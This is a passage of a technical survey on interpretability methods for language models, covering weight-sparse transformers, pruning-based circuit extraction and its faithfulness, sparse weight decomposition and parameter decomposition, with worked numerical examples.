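The models have the general design of GPT-2, usually with eight layers and a 2,048-dimensional residual stream, and are trained on Python code. After every training step, the program keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, keeping two entries of a matrix containing 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7 would leave 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7.

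A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because the program still calculates a gradient for it and a large enough update at a later step can lift it above one of the surviving weights. All weights can be nonzero when training begins, and the share allowed to be nonzero falls steadily over the first half of the run. To reduce the number of dead neurons, the program avoids leaving any neuron with fewer than four nonzero weights.

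The models also have some activation sparsity. In most places inside each layer, only the largest quarter of the values stay nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that this helps, but that much stronger activation sparsity worsens the tradeoff between capability and circuit size.

The models include one deliberately dense part, a table that raises or lowers the score of each possible next token based only on the current token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, more than the 0.9 million nonzero weights of the sparsest models in the main comparison. Its entries are easy to explain because each one only reflects how likely one token is to follow another. The table also means that the sparse weights don't have to store these pairs.

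### Nodes, edges and pruning

A node is one neuron, one query, key or value channel of an attention head, or one point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel (a coordinate of the residual stream). An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The smallest possible MLP circuit has three nodes and two edges, with one neuron reading from one residual channel and writing to one residual channel.

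Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Another is to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, a pruning procedure searches for the smallest set of nodes that can perform it alone. Each node gets a trainable number, which a step function converts to "keep" or "remove". Removed nodes are fixed at their average value over the training text, which is called mean ablation. Training minimizes the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept. Because the step function has zero gradient, training uses a workaround like the one Drori uses for his masks. A final search finds the number of nodes at which the task loss reaches 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

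The circuit contains the same nodes for every prompt and every token of the task, whereas an attribution graph covers a single prompt.

### A circuit that closes strings

The clearest published circuit chooses the quotation mark that closes a string. The model should close `print("Circuit sparsity` with a double quotation mark and `print('Circuit sparsity` with a single one. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. These are its parts, with the numbers Gao and colleagues use for them.

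| Part | Nodes | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Residual channels 205 and 207, read by the first MLP layer | 2 | One marks an opening double quotation mark, the other an opening single one |
| Neurons 2790 and 863 of that layer | 2 | Combine the two signals |
| Channel 985, written by the MLP layer and read by an attention layer | 2 | Quote detector: positive on both kinds of mark |
| Channel 460, written and read by the same layers | 2 | Quote type: positive for double, negative for single |
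| Key channel 1 of attention head 82 | 1 | Takes the quote detector's signal, so that later tokens can find the opening mark |
| Query channel 1 of the same head | 1 | Positive and nearly constant, so that the last token always looks for an opening mark |
| Value channel 0 of the same head | 1 | Carries the quote type |
| Channel 83, written by the attention layer | 1 | Tells the last token how the string began |

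The attention head compares the last token's query with every earlier token's key. Suppose the comparison gives a score of 8 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at 20 other tokens. The softmax then puts e⁸/(e⁸ + 20), or more than 99%, of the attention on the opening mark, and the head copies that token's quote type into channel 83. A positive value in that channel favours a double closing mark, and a negative value favours a single one.

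OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the same process as a simple algorithm that marks the quotes, detects and classifies them, finds the earlier one and copies its type. This explanation is complete in a way that few transcoder explanations are, because it includes the attention step, which attribution graphs usually hold fixed, and has no error nodes.

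The explanation is a little less complete outside the task. Across all training text, replacing the query channel with a constant raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, while zeroing it raised the loss by 0.000147, so the constant preserves about 82% of what the query contributes. The two neurons, the query-key pair and the value channel have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 presumably matter for other text. Gao and colleagues found that only some of the nodes keep exactly the same meaning across all training text.

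### Using a circuit to fool the model

A circuit for a harder task decides whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. One value channel of an attention head in layer 2 is active at each opening bracket, and the head averages this channel over all tokens so far. Another head, in layer 4, compares the average with a threshold, and a high average means the list is nested and needs two brackets.

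Averaging is a poor way to count opening brackets because the result depends on the number of tokens. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05. The model should therefore treat a long nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues tested this on the complete, unpruned model, which did start to close long nested lists with a single bracket. Similarly capable dense models made the same mistake. A stray opening bracket in a comment above a flat list could also cause the opposite error in the sparse model.

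A successful prediction about unfamiliar inputs is much better evidence than a low task loss. A commenter wanted this kind of test from Lange and colleagues.

The explanation is also longer and less complete than the one for quotation marks. Its six main channels have 283 edges. Gao and colleagues did not describe another 59 attention channels and neurons, which have 1,217 edges. They studied only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

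### Circuit size, sparsity and scale

When a sparse and a dense model had similar loss on the training text, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges, averaged over the tasks. This ratio was roughly the same at every target task loss.

A small circuit that can do a task might still be irrelevant to how the full model does it. Gao and colleagues therefore ran the reverse test, ablating only the circuit's nodes and leaving the rest of the network intact. The task loss rose sharply, so the rest of the network doesn't contain a good backup.

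Making a model sparser without changing its size gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. Each neuron then has fewer nonzero weights on average. For example, a million nonzero weights come to 100 per neuron in a model with 10,000 neurons, but only 10 per neuron in a model with 100,000. The larger model also has more possible positions for its nonzero weights, so it can represent everything the smaller one can and more. Training for longer improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

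Average circuits on the plot of this trade-off have roughly 500 to 4,000 edges, so the quotation mark circuit, with nine, is far from typical. In the circuits for harder tasks, some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other things, and some nodes carry information in how active they are as well as whether they are active. For instance, one node in the bracket circuit has three meaningful levels of activity, which correspond to being outside a list, in a list and in a nested list.

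Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits this readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still lists this limit and the compute required as unsolved problems.

### Does pruning find the circuit that the model uses?

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) gives the most detailed criticism. Drori trained two-layer sparse and dense models on simple stories and pruned them for three language tasks. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits, as Gao and colleagues had found, though only two of the three sparse models beat the dense one at telling questions from statements. The circuits also looked interpretable, but he found four signs that they could misrepresent the model.

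Pruning found a circuit for a nonsensical task. Drori's task was to predict "when" after text with a female name, such as "when rita went to the woods," and "is" if the name was male. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, predicting "she" or "he", took about 10 nodes.

In a pruned circuit for the sensible task, an attention head attended equally to all tokens, whereas in the full model it attended mainly to the name. The circuit still worked because it kept only value channels that are nearly inactive on everything except names.

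Pruning changed what some nodes represented. One node's activation was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned model. Another node distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.

Lastly, circuits could fail on inputs slightly different from those used for pruning. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the right pronoun matches the first name. If the two names always have opposite genders, a circuit can also succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. Drori pruned only on prompts with opposite-gender names, 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when both names had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those same-gender prompts, so it can't have been using that shortcut.

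This may count only partly against the original results, because the reverse test of Gao and colleagues should expose the nonsense circuit. Deleting 30 nodes can't ruin a task that the full model never did. The test wouldn't expose a node that changes its role, since the full model may need that node for a different reason. Drori also set removed nodes to zero, which gave him smaller circuits than mean ablation did. He later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it needed about 100 nodes to match a pronoun to a name. The difference in size surprised a commenter, who had generally found the opposite.

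Normalisation causes part of the problem. Removing nodes shrinks the residual stream, and the last normalisation step scales it back up, so a few surviving nodes that push weakly towards the right answer can have a large effect. When Drori held the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. They handled same-gender prompts better in one model but worse in another, so this correction isn't sufficient.

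Another commenter suspected that, more generally, someone who can remove many nodes at once can choose removals whose effects cancel to give the desired answer. The commenter suggested letting an adversary put back some of the removed nodes, choosing those that do the most damage, so that a circuit that depends on such cancellations would fail.

Gao and colleagues had acknowledged part of this. A stricter test replaces each supposedly irrelevant node's value with one taken from random training text, and in early experiments this was much harder for their circuits to pass than mean ablation. Drori stresses that his results concern pruning and are little evidence of whether sparse training is promising. But the factor of 16 compares the smallest pruned circuits that can do a task, which may not be the ones the models use. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with a stricter pruning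 method.

### Can single weights be described?

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) remove one MLP weight at a time from the full, unpruned model and test whether a short condition can identify where in ordinary text that weight matters.

For each weight, they find the tokens at which its removal changes the model's predictions most. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads these passages and writes up to 100 candidate conditions as small Python functions. A candidate might be true whenever the current token is "import" or "from". It then has to pass two checks:

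- **Recovery.** With the weight restored only where the condition is true, how much of the damage disappears?
- **Inverse.** With the weight restored only where the condition is false, how much of the damage disappears?

A good condition has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the condition holds leaves a rise of 0.0001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only where the condition doesn't hold leaves a rise of 0.0008, the inverse is 0.2. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim accept a weight if its recovery is at least 0.75 and its inverse is at most 0.25. The condition must also be false on at least half of all tokens, or one that is nearly always true could pass.

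They compared the code model of Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's work, and Pythia-70M, and counted only nonzero weights. The table's last column is the strictest because a weight must pass reliably across ten further samples of text.

| Model | Weights | Pass on the text used to write the condition | Pass on new text | Pass reliably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code model | sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
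| Drori's sparse model | sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

(The abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns.)

Drori's two models offer the cleanest comparison, because both were trained on the same stories. The share of weights that can be reliably described is over six times larger in the sparse one. Dense models' scores are noisier because removing a single weight usually has a tiny effect, but the sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size. When three other language models wrote the descriptions, the ranking of the four models stayed the same, but the percentages changed by up to about 30 points.

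Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights fail the strictest test. The true share of describable weights could be higher, because the conditions mostly depend on one token and its neighbours and can't express ideas such as "inside an open string". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also conclude that the great majority of parameters have explanations, but this is almost entirely because they count every zero weight as trivially interpretable, and 98 or 99% of the weights were set to zero.

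The successful descriptions of weights can be more specific than descriptions of neurons. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights, some of which matter for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. We learn from this when each weight matters but not what it contributes to the computation, and descriptions of the transforms in a MOLT have the same limitation. Covering even the sparsest models in the scaling comparison would also take hundreds of thousands of such descriptions.

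### What sparse training costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that their models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar capability. If only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, running the model as an ordinary dense model means that 999 of every 1,000 multiplications are by zero.

Skipping the zero weights helps less than one might expect because current chips are built to multiply dense matrices. On Nvidia's H100, the units for dense matrix multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Using the slower units to process only the nonzero weights is worthwhile when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero. During training, the program must also calculate gradients for the zero weights to determine which of them to make nonzero again.

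Better software and fewer dead neurons could make training more efficient. But Gao and colleagues think that scattered sparse weights can never match the efficiency of dense ones, even on chips designed for them, because such a chip would need extra space for wiring to route each weight separately. They conclude that nobody will train a frontier model this way. They hope instead to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3 and find patterns in them that also occur in frontier models. It is encouraging that dense models share the bracket mistake, and that sparse and dense models have trouble with largely the same tokens.

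### Bridges to an existing model

Gao and colleagues use bridges to connect a sparse model more directly to a trained dense one. They train the sparse model alongside the dense model, with a bridge before every attention layer and every MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates back. The decoder is a linear map, and the encoder is a linear map followed by a step that keeps only the largest values, so a bridge is a kind of SAE whose features are the sparse model's residual channels.

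With h_i for the dense model's residual stream before layer i, s_i for the sparse model's, f_i for the encoder and g_i for the decoder, the first bridge loss is

Σ_i [NMSE(f_i(h_i), s_i) + NMSE(g_i(s_i), h_i)]

where NMSE is the normalised mean squared error. It trains the bridges to translate accurately in both directions.

Two further losses use hybrid runs of the dense and sparse models. In one, the dense model processes the text up to layer i, the encoder translates the result, and the sparse model does the rest. In the other, the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes. Each loss is the KL divergence between the hybrid's predictions and the dense model's, summed over all i. The sparse model also keeps its ordinary training loss on text.

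Because the two models have to agree before every layer, the sparse one can't skip steps as a cross-layer transcoder can. But within a single layer, it can still produce the right output in the wrong way, just as an ordinary transcoder can. Comparing the Jacobians of matching layers would be one way to check for this, but no one seems to have done it.

The bridges also aren't quite a substitute for a transcoder. To replace only one MLP layer of the dense model, we would have to encode the residual stream, run the sparse layer and decode the result. This switches models twice, while the hybrid runs in training switch only once. A four-layer model has four attention layers and four MLP layers, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to mix the two models, and training covers fewer than 20 of them. The decoder would also have to rebuild the entire residual stream, while a transcoder supplies only the MLP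 layer's contribution. Gao and colleagues don't report the replacement loss for a swap like this.

### Editing the dense model through a bridge

What they did test was whether an edit that makes sense in the sparse model has the expected effect in the dense one. They picked a channel in a sparse circuit, measured how its activation differs between two versions of a prompt, and used the decoder to turn the difference into a change to the dense model's activations:

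change = strength × (activation in the other version − activation in this version) × (the channel's decoder vector)

If a quote-type channel is 2 in a string with a double quotation mark and −2 in one with a single quotation mark, the difference is −4. At a strength of 0.5, the edit adds −2 times the decoder vector, after correcting for the two models' different scales.

Gao and colleagues tried this on one four-layer dense model, with a separate four-layer sparse model for each of two tasks. When they changed the quote-type channel from double to single before the last attention layer, the dense model's probability of a closing single quote rose steeply. The other channel marks lines that begin with "if", "while" or "except", which should end in a colon. Changing it on a line with `return True` made the dense model more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker.

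This shows that the bridge can find directions in the dense model that carry these two pieces of information, but not that the dense model computes them with the sparse model's circuit. Strengthening an SAE feature for the quote type could have the same effect. A better test would remove an edge from the sparse circuit, predict which dense computation should fail, and check whether it does. Gao and colleagues call the work on bridges preliminary, and there appears to be no larger test from 2026. Drori trained bridges with his sparse models and included them in his public code, but none of his results use them.

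So far, this is therefore a poor trade-off for someone who wants to understand an existing model. The sparse model's own circuits are easier to read than anything a transcoder has produced, but using them to explain the dense model raises the question of faithfulness again and takes much more compute than training a transcoder. Gao and colleagues suggest saving compute by bridging a frontier model only on a narrow set of texts, such as those that involve deception or refusals. A sparse model trained this way could miss what the large model does on other texts, though that may be acceptable if the aim is to check one kind of behaviour.

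Other researchers try to add sparsity to an existing model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) starts from a trained model's weights and continues training until each token attends to only a few others, but this leaves the MLP layers as they were. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) instead splits a trained model's weight matrices into sparse factors, which avoids training a second model.

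## Splitting a trained model's weight matrices into sparse factors

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues approximate a weight matrix by the product of two sparse matrices, and leave the layer's neurons and activation function unchanged. This makes Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD) much less able than a transcoder to compute the output by a different mechanism from the original layer's. It also places SWD's units between polysemantic neurons and raw coordinates of the residual stream, which makes them hard to describe.

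### Factoring a matrix

Let h be the vector that enters a weight matrix W, written as a row, so that hW is the output. SWD looks for factors A and B such that

W ≈ AB

where A has one column for each unit and B has one row for each unit. Unit i computes

z_i = h · (column i of A)

and adds z_i times row i of B to the output. It reads only the inputs for which its column has a nonzero entry, and writes only to the outputs for which its row has one. Each nonzero entry counts as an edge. The units have no activation function, and nothing keeps them inactive on most tokens, so the sparsity is entirely in the weights.

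Take a matrix with three inputs (rows) and three outputs (columns):

W = [[2, 4, 2], [1, 2, 3], [3, 6, 4]]

A unit with read weights (2, 1, 3) and write weights (1, 2, 1) gives [[2, 4, 2], [1, 2, 1], [3, 6, 3]]. This matches W except in the third output, which needs 2 more from input 2 and 1 more from input 3. A second unit with read weights (0, 2, 1) and write weights (0, 0, 1) adds both. The two units have nine edges, as many as W has entries, so factoring saves nothing here. It can save more in larger matrices, since a unit that reads 100 inputs and writes to 100 outputs fills in 10,000 entries with 200 edges.

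If we may use only eight edges and keep the large unit as it is, we must drop one of the small unit's inputs. Dropping input 2 leaves a squared error of 4 in the matrix, and dropping input 3 leaves 1. But if input 2 has an average square of 1 on real text and input 3 has an average square of 9, we should drop input 2, because that causes an average squared error of 4 in the output, compared with 9 for input 3.

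Yan and colleagues build this into the objective. They minimise the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

over a sample of real activations (the calibration data), with a limit K on the total number of edges. This average equals the trace of (W − AB)ᵀ G (W − AB), where the Gram matrix G is the average of hᵀh. Its diagonal contains the average squares of the inputs, 1 and 9 in the example. The other entries contain the average products of pairs of inputs, which matter because errors on two correlated inputs can cancel or add up.

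Finding the best factors is too hard for large matrices, so Yan and colleagues use an approximate solver from research on model compression. It gives each factor a fixed number of edges, then alternates between updating A and B, holding the other fixed, for 40 rounds on GPT-2. Each update solves a least-squares problem, keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Finally, the solver keeps the zeros in place and refits B's nonzero entries. In the example without calibration data, where the small unit reads only input 2, one refit of the write weights raises the large unit's third write weight from 1 to about 1.23. The refit also adjusts the small unit's write weight, and together these changes reduce the squared error from 1 to about 0.31.

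The output matrix W of an MLP layer in GPT-2 Small maps 3,072 neurons to 768 residual coordinates, and SWD splits it into 768 units. In the setting used for most comparisons, the factors together have half as many nonzero entries as W, which gives each unit 1,536 edges on average. The solver's settings imply that about 1,344 of these edges come from neurons and 192 go to residual coordinates. A sparser setting, with a quarter as many nonzero entries as W, still leaves 576 neurons per unit, too many for anyone to describe the unit by reading through its inputs.

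### Extracting a circuit

Yan and colleagues evaluate the units by finding circuits for four tasks. In the greater-than task, the model must complete a range of years with a later year. In indirect-object identification, it must identify who received something. The other two tasks are naming the next argument in a Python docstring and choosing a gendered pronoun.

The task score is the model's average logit for correct answers minus its average logit for wrong ones. (A logit is a token's score before the softmax.) To estimate how much a unit contributes, they multiply its activation by the gradient of the task score with respect to that activation, count negative results as zero and average over training examples. They rank the units in this way and test the top k on new examples with two interventions:

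- **Sufficiency.** They keep the top k units and fix all others at their average activations, then divide the resulting task score by the score with every unit working.
- **Necessity.** They fix the top k units at their averages, keep the others and measure how far the task score falls.

Both results are measured relative to the replacement's own performance, so a circuit can look better just because its replacement is less accurate. Suppose one replacement has a task score of 3 and a less accurate one has a score of 2. A circuit with a score of 1.9 would have a sufficiency of 63% in the first replacement but 95% in the second. Yan and colleagues therefore compare circuits mainly between replacements whose losses on general text differ by at most 0.001 nats before any pruning. This is a sensible rule, but two replacements with the same average loss can still differ on a particular task.

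### Results on single matrices

In the main tests, each method replaces only the output matrix of one middle MLP layer. The table shows how much text the replacements needed and how much they changed the model's loss. The transcoder figures are for the narrower of two sizes.

| Model | SWD tokens | SWD loss change | Transcoder tokens | Transcoder loss change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 16,384 | +0.0009 | 2.05 million | +0.0005 |
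| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1,024 | +0.0012 | 25.2 million | +0.0017 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,024 | +0.0007 | 33.6 million | −0.0001 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | +0.0007 | 25.2 million | +0.0015 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2,048 | −0.0004 | 134 million | +0.0004 |

SWD used less than 1% of the transcoder's data in every case. This compares amounts of text, which Yan and colleagues warn against equating with compute. On the largest model, the SWD replacement slightly lowered the loss. Replacing one of the many matrices in a 27-billion-parameter model has little effect on its average loss, so a match within 0.001 is weaker evidence there than on GPT-2.

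The SWD circuits had substantially fewer edges on all the tasks tested. In a version of the GPT-2 test that set removed units to zero instead of their averages, SWD's greater-than circuit needed 12,303 edges to keep the full task score, while the transcoder's needed 184,320. The SWD figure comes from its sparser setting, whose loss change of +0.0083 is outside the matching rule. Each transcoder feature at this site has 3,840 edges, so the transcoder's circuit contains 48 features, while the SWD circuit has about 16 units if they are of average size. SWD therefore needed fewer units, but much of the fifteenfold gap arises because each unit has fewer edges.

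The number of edges is a questionable measure of how much a person has to read. People describe a transcoder feature from the text that activates it, without reading its 3,840 weights, and transcoder training does nothing to reduce the number of nonzero weights. Counting units is fairer but may still favour SWD. Different transcoder features are active on different prompts, and a circuit for the whole task has to include the important features from all of them. For a single prompt the transcoder might need very few features, while SWD uses all 768 units on every token.

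These tests also use the transcoder in an unusual way, because its ReLU features must approximate a linear map instead of a whole MLP layer. Representing one direction exactly therefore takes two features, one for positive values and one for negative values, while a single SWD unit handles both signs.

A set of units can also easily be sufficient when everything outside one matrix still works normally. In a variant discussed below, three units were enough for 96% of the docstring score. Those three units may do something important, or the task may barely depend on that layer's MLP. Measuring the score with no units kept would show which explanation is right.

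### Replacing a whole MLP layer

A fairer test uses the transcoder to replace an entire MLP layer, as is usual. For layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, Yan and colleagues used SWD to factor both of the MLP's matrices and kept the original activation function (GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU) between them. The loss rose by 0.0040 with SWD and by 0.0035 with a transcoder that had 24,576 features. The transcoder was trained on 6.29 million tokens, compared with 16,384 for SWD.

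In the circuit results, SWD often needed fewer edges to reach the same necessity, but the transcoder was competitive in several comparisons of sufficiency and number of units. SWD's large advantage on circuits thus doesn't carry over to the task transcoders were designed for, although its advantage in data does.

The neurons also make the units in the input matrix harder to treat separately. Suppose a ReLU neuron has a bias of −1 and receives 1 from each of two units, so that its activation is 1. Removing either unit or both lowers the activation to 0, so the separate effects add up to 2 but the joint effect is 1. Yan and colleagues measured such departures from addition among 128 strong units in GPT-2's layer 8. On a scale where 0 means that the effects add, the average pair scored 0.09 and the highest 0.22, so interactions were widespread but moderate. Among units in the output matrix,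 which come after the neurons, contributions were almost uncorrelated apart from a few pairs.

### Factoring every matrix in GPT-2

Small errors add up when SWD replaces all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small. With 26.8 million edges, about 32% of the original number of weights, the loss on held-out text was 3.90. Yan and colleagues then trained the nonzero values for another 16.4 million tokens while keeping the zeros fixed, which lowered the loss to 3.44. A weight-sparse model of Gao and colleagues' design with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 after training from scratch on 2.88 billion tokens.

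The saving is large because GPT-2 was already trained. However, the extra training rewards correct next-word predictions rather than agreement with GPT-2, so the tuned factors could become less faithful to how GPT-2 computes its output. A loss based on each matrix's original output would reduce this risk.

The sparse model was a somewhat weak baseline because it had completed only 58% of its scheduled training and its circuits could include only MLP neurons. Both methods did about equally well on the greater-than and pronoun tasks. On the other two, removing the sparse model's circuits had almost no effect or slightly improved its answers. Earlier work traced indirect-object identification mainly to attention heads, so leaving attention out of the search may explain much of that failure.

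### Does the sparsity matter?

Any factorization yields units, so the good results might not depend on sparsity. Yan and colleagues tested this by factoring the same GPT-2 matrix W in two ways, one using the singular value decomposition and the other using random perpendicular write directions. Both reproduced W almost perfectly, but their units were dense.

Both needed more edges than SWD for the same sufficiency or necessity, as expected, since each dense unit has 3,840 edges and each SWD unit has 1,536 on average. The number of units is a more informative comparison. SWD needed fewer units in most cases, but the dense factors were competitive on indirect-object identification and for small effects on the docstring task. Sparse factors therefore seem to give somewhat better units, though their advantage is less consistent in unit counts than in edge counts.

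SWD can also work from the weights alone, without any text. Replacing G with the identity matrix makes the solver treat all input directions as equally important. In the sparser setting, the product AB then differed from W by 37% of W's overall size, compared with 41% when the solver used calibration data. But the calibrated version had the lower loss when there were few edges, because its errors were in directions that real activations seldom take. The version without data still gave usable circuits, including the docstring circuit with three units. Its main advantage is that researchers could apply it at every step of a model's training without running the model on text, though Yan and colleagues leave this for future work.

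### Can the units be described?

The neurons that a unit reads have a definite role because GELU acts on each of them separately, but the residual coordinates have no such role. Apart from details of normalisation, we could rotate the whole residual stream and adjust every matrix to compensate, and the model would compute exactly the same outputs. A transcoder's features would rotate along with the stream, but SWD would find different units, because a row with many zeros before the rotation would generally have few afterwards. In the weight-sparse models, training could make individual coordinates meaningful, but nothing comparable in GPT-2's training encouraged this.

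Even with the coordinates fixed, the factors aren't unique. In the small example above, W can also be reproduced exactly with nine edges by using one unit with read weights (2, 1, 3) and write weights (1, 2, 0), and another with read weights (2, 3, 4) and write weights (0, 0, 1). The earlier version has a unit that writes to all three outputs and another that makes corrections, while this one has a separate unit for the third output. Both have the same error and edge count, so we can't use those measures to decide which is the better account. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their units can depend on the calibration data, the starting point and the number of edges.

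There is little direct evidence that people could describe the units. Yan and colleagues took six high-ranking units from a greater-than circuit, collected the 20 passages in which each was strongest, and asked a language model for a label. Four of the labels concerned numbers, quantities or measurements, which fits the task. But the passages came from only 2,048 tokens of Wikipedia text, and most of the printed excerpts are about lobsters and include body lengths in centimetres and years of scientific publication. Many different units could look like number detectors in text with so many numbers. Detection or fuzzing scores on a large collection of text would be much better evidence and would allow a comparison with transcoders.

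They also used one unit to edit GPT-2. Changing what the unit writes increased the model's preference for "down" over "left" after "The opposite of up is" by 0.216, with little effect on seven unrelated prompts. The model already preferred "down" by 3.26, so the edit only slightly strengthened a correct answer.

### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition also splits weights into small pieces, but looks for pieces that matter only on some inputs. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, apply it to a whole language model and call their version VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition). They write each weight matrix as

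W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each subcomponent c reads along the vector V_c and writes along U_c. Both vectors are dense, and there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Δ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents leave out, and training keeps it small.

In the earliest version of the method, every component was as large as the entire model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced the rank-one pieces to make components smaller. For an MLP matrix of the size in VPD's test model, a rank-one piece takes 3,840 numbers, while a component as large as the model would take about 28 million.

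A separate network reads the model's activations and gives each subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. If g is 0, it should be possible to weaken or remove the subcomponent there without changing the model's predictions. To test this, training multiplies each subcomponent by a number between g and 1 and compares the altered model's predictions with the original's. The full loss is

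L = β₁·L_adversarial + β₂·L_random + β₃·L_importance + β₄·L_frequency + β₅·L_Δ

The first two terms are KL divergences under these alterations. In one, an optimiser chooses the multipliers to maximise the divergence, and in the other the multipliers are random. L_importance penalises every importance above zero, and L_Δ penalises the size of Δ.

L_frequency discourages subcomponents that do unrelated jobs on different texts. Before averaging, a subcomponent with an importance of 1 on n tokens adds n·log₂(1 + n) to the penalty. One that matters on six tokens adds 16.8, and splitting it into two that each matter on three of those tokens reduces the total to 12.

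Multiplying each unimportant subcomponent by a random number is a stricter test than removing them all together, because it detects subcomponents that cancel each other out. Suppose two of them add 5 and −5 to the same logit. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one changes the logit by 5, so both are part of the computation. Random multipliers also penalize lookup tables like Olah's datapoint features. If training split one mechanism into 100 pieces, each able to reproduce the output on one text by itself, keeping only the right piece would work perfectly. With random multipliers, many of the other 99 would also be partly on, and the output would be far too large.

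### What VPD found in a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices into subcomponents. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and an average of 205 mattered on each token. Running the model with only those 205 or so raised its loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after 12% of its training compute.

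They also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. VPD damaged predictions less for a given number of active units or active parameters. But VPD was trained on the model's final predictions, while the transcoders were trained on each layer's output. When both methods were trained on the same objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead, though its results depended less on the evaluation objective.

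In a test of whether VPD's subcomponents respond to recognisable things, a language model saw several passages that activate a subcomponent and one that doesn't, and had to pick the odd one out. VPD did about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, provided that importances below 0.1 counted as zero. Unlike transcoders, VPD kept about the same number of subcomponents in use, 6,500 to 7,000, when its capacity ranged from half to four times the usual. This is good evidence that VPD avoids feature splitting.

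One subcomponent was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". When Bushnaq and colleagues changed its write vector to favour the letter "o", the model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. This shows that the description of at least one subcomponent was accurate enough to guide an edit. However, they chose this case because it looked easy, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the edit.

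VPD keeps the original neurons, as SWD does. Bushnaq and colleagues trace influence between subcomponents with gradients, which show how strongly one affects another on a given prompt but not the function that connects them. They regard this as an incomplete explanation and have only begun to study how subcomponents combine inside the neurons. A commenter on the announcement, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, expected VPD to have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if they are all active on every token.

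### Circuits that survive only friendly tests

After "The princess lost", the small model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the fewest subcomponents that could produce this prediction with all others removed, and found six. These form two paths. One carries the information that "princess" is female, and the other reflects that a pronoun often follows "lost". With only these six subcomponents, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

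An optimiser then put back the removed subcomponents at whatever strengths did the most damage, and the probability of "her" dropped below 0.0005. A circuit trained to withstand this needed 150 subcomponents and kept the probability at 0.443. The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her" but not to suppress the paths that lead to other words, as the full model must.

It is not settled how strong the adversary should be. On ordinary text, VPD's KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial optimisation but 25 after 160, so the decomposition fails under a strong enough attack. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance may be undesirable, because an adversary can combine many small pieces of meaningless interference into a large effect.

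The SWD circuits have been tested only with removed units fixed at their averages or at zero. This kind of test is easier to pass, and Drori found that it could produce misleading circuits in weight-sparse models. A circuit of 16 units may therefore be the smallest set that can do a task, while the model uses many more.

Yan and colleagues compared SWD with a version of VPD that lacks its main safeguard, the random and adversarial alterations. When they trained VPD with its original objective on a single GPT-2 matrix, it did not get close enough to the original loss for a matched comparison, even after 1.6 billion tokens. They therefore replaced that objective with the error in the matrix's output plus a penalty on importance. This variant matched the loss on GPT-2 after 4.19 million tokens, and its circuits needed more edges than SWD's. The result is weak evidence about the circuits that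 Bushnaq and colleagues extract with VPD, which are larger because they have to withstand an adversary.

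## The model's own neurons, kept only when strongly active

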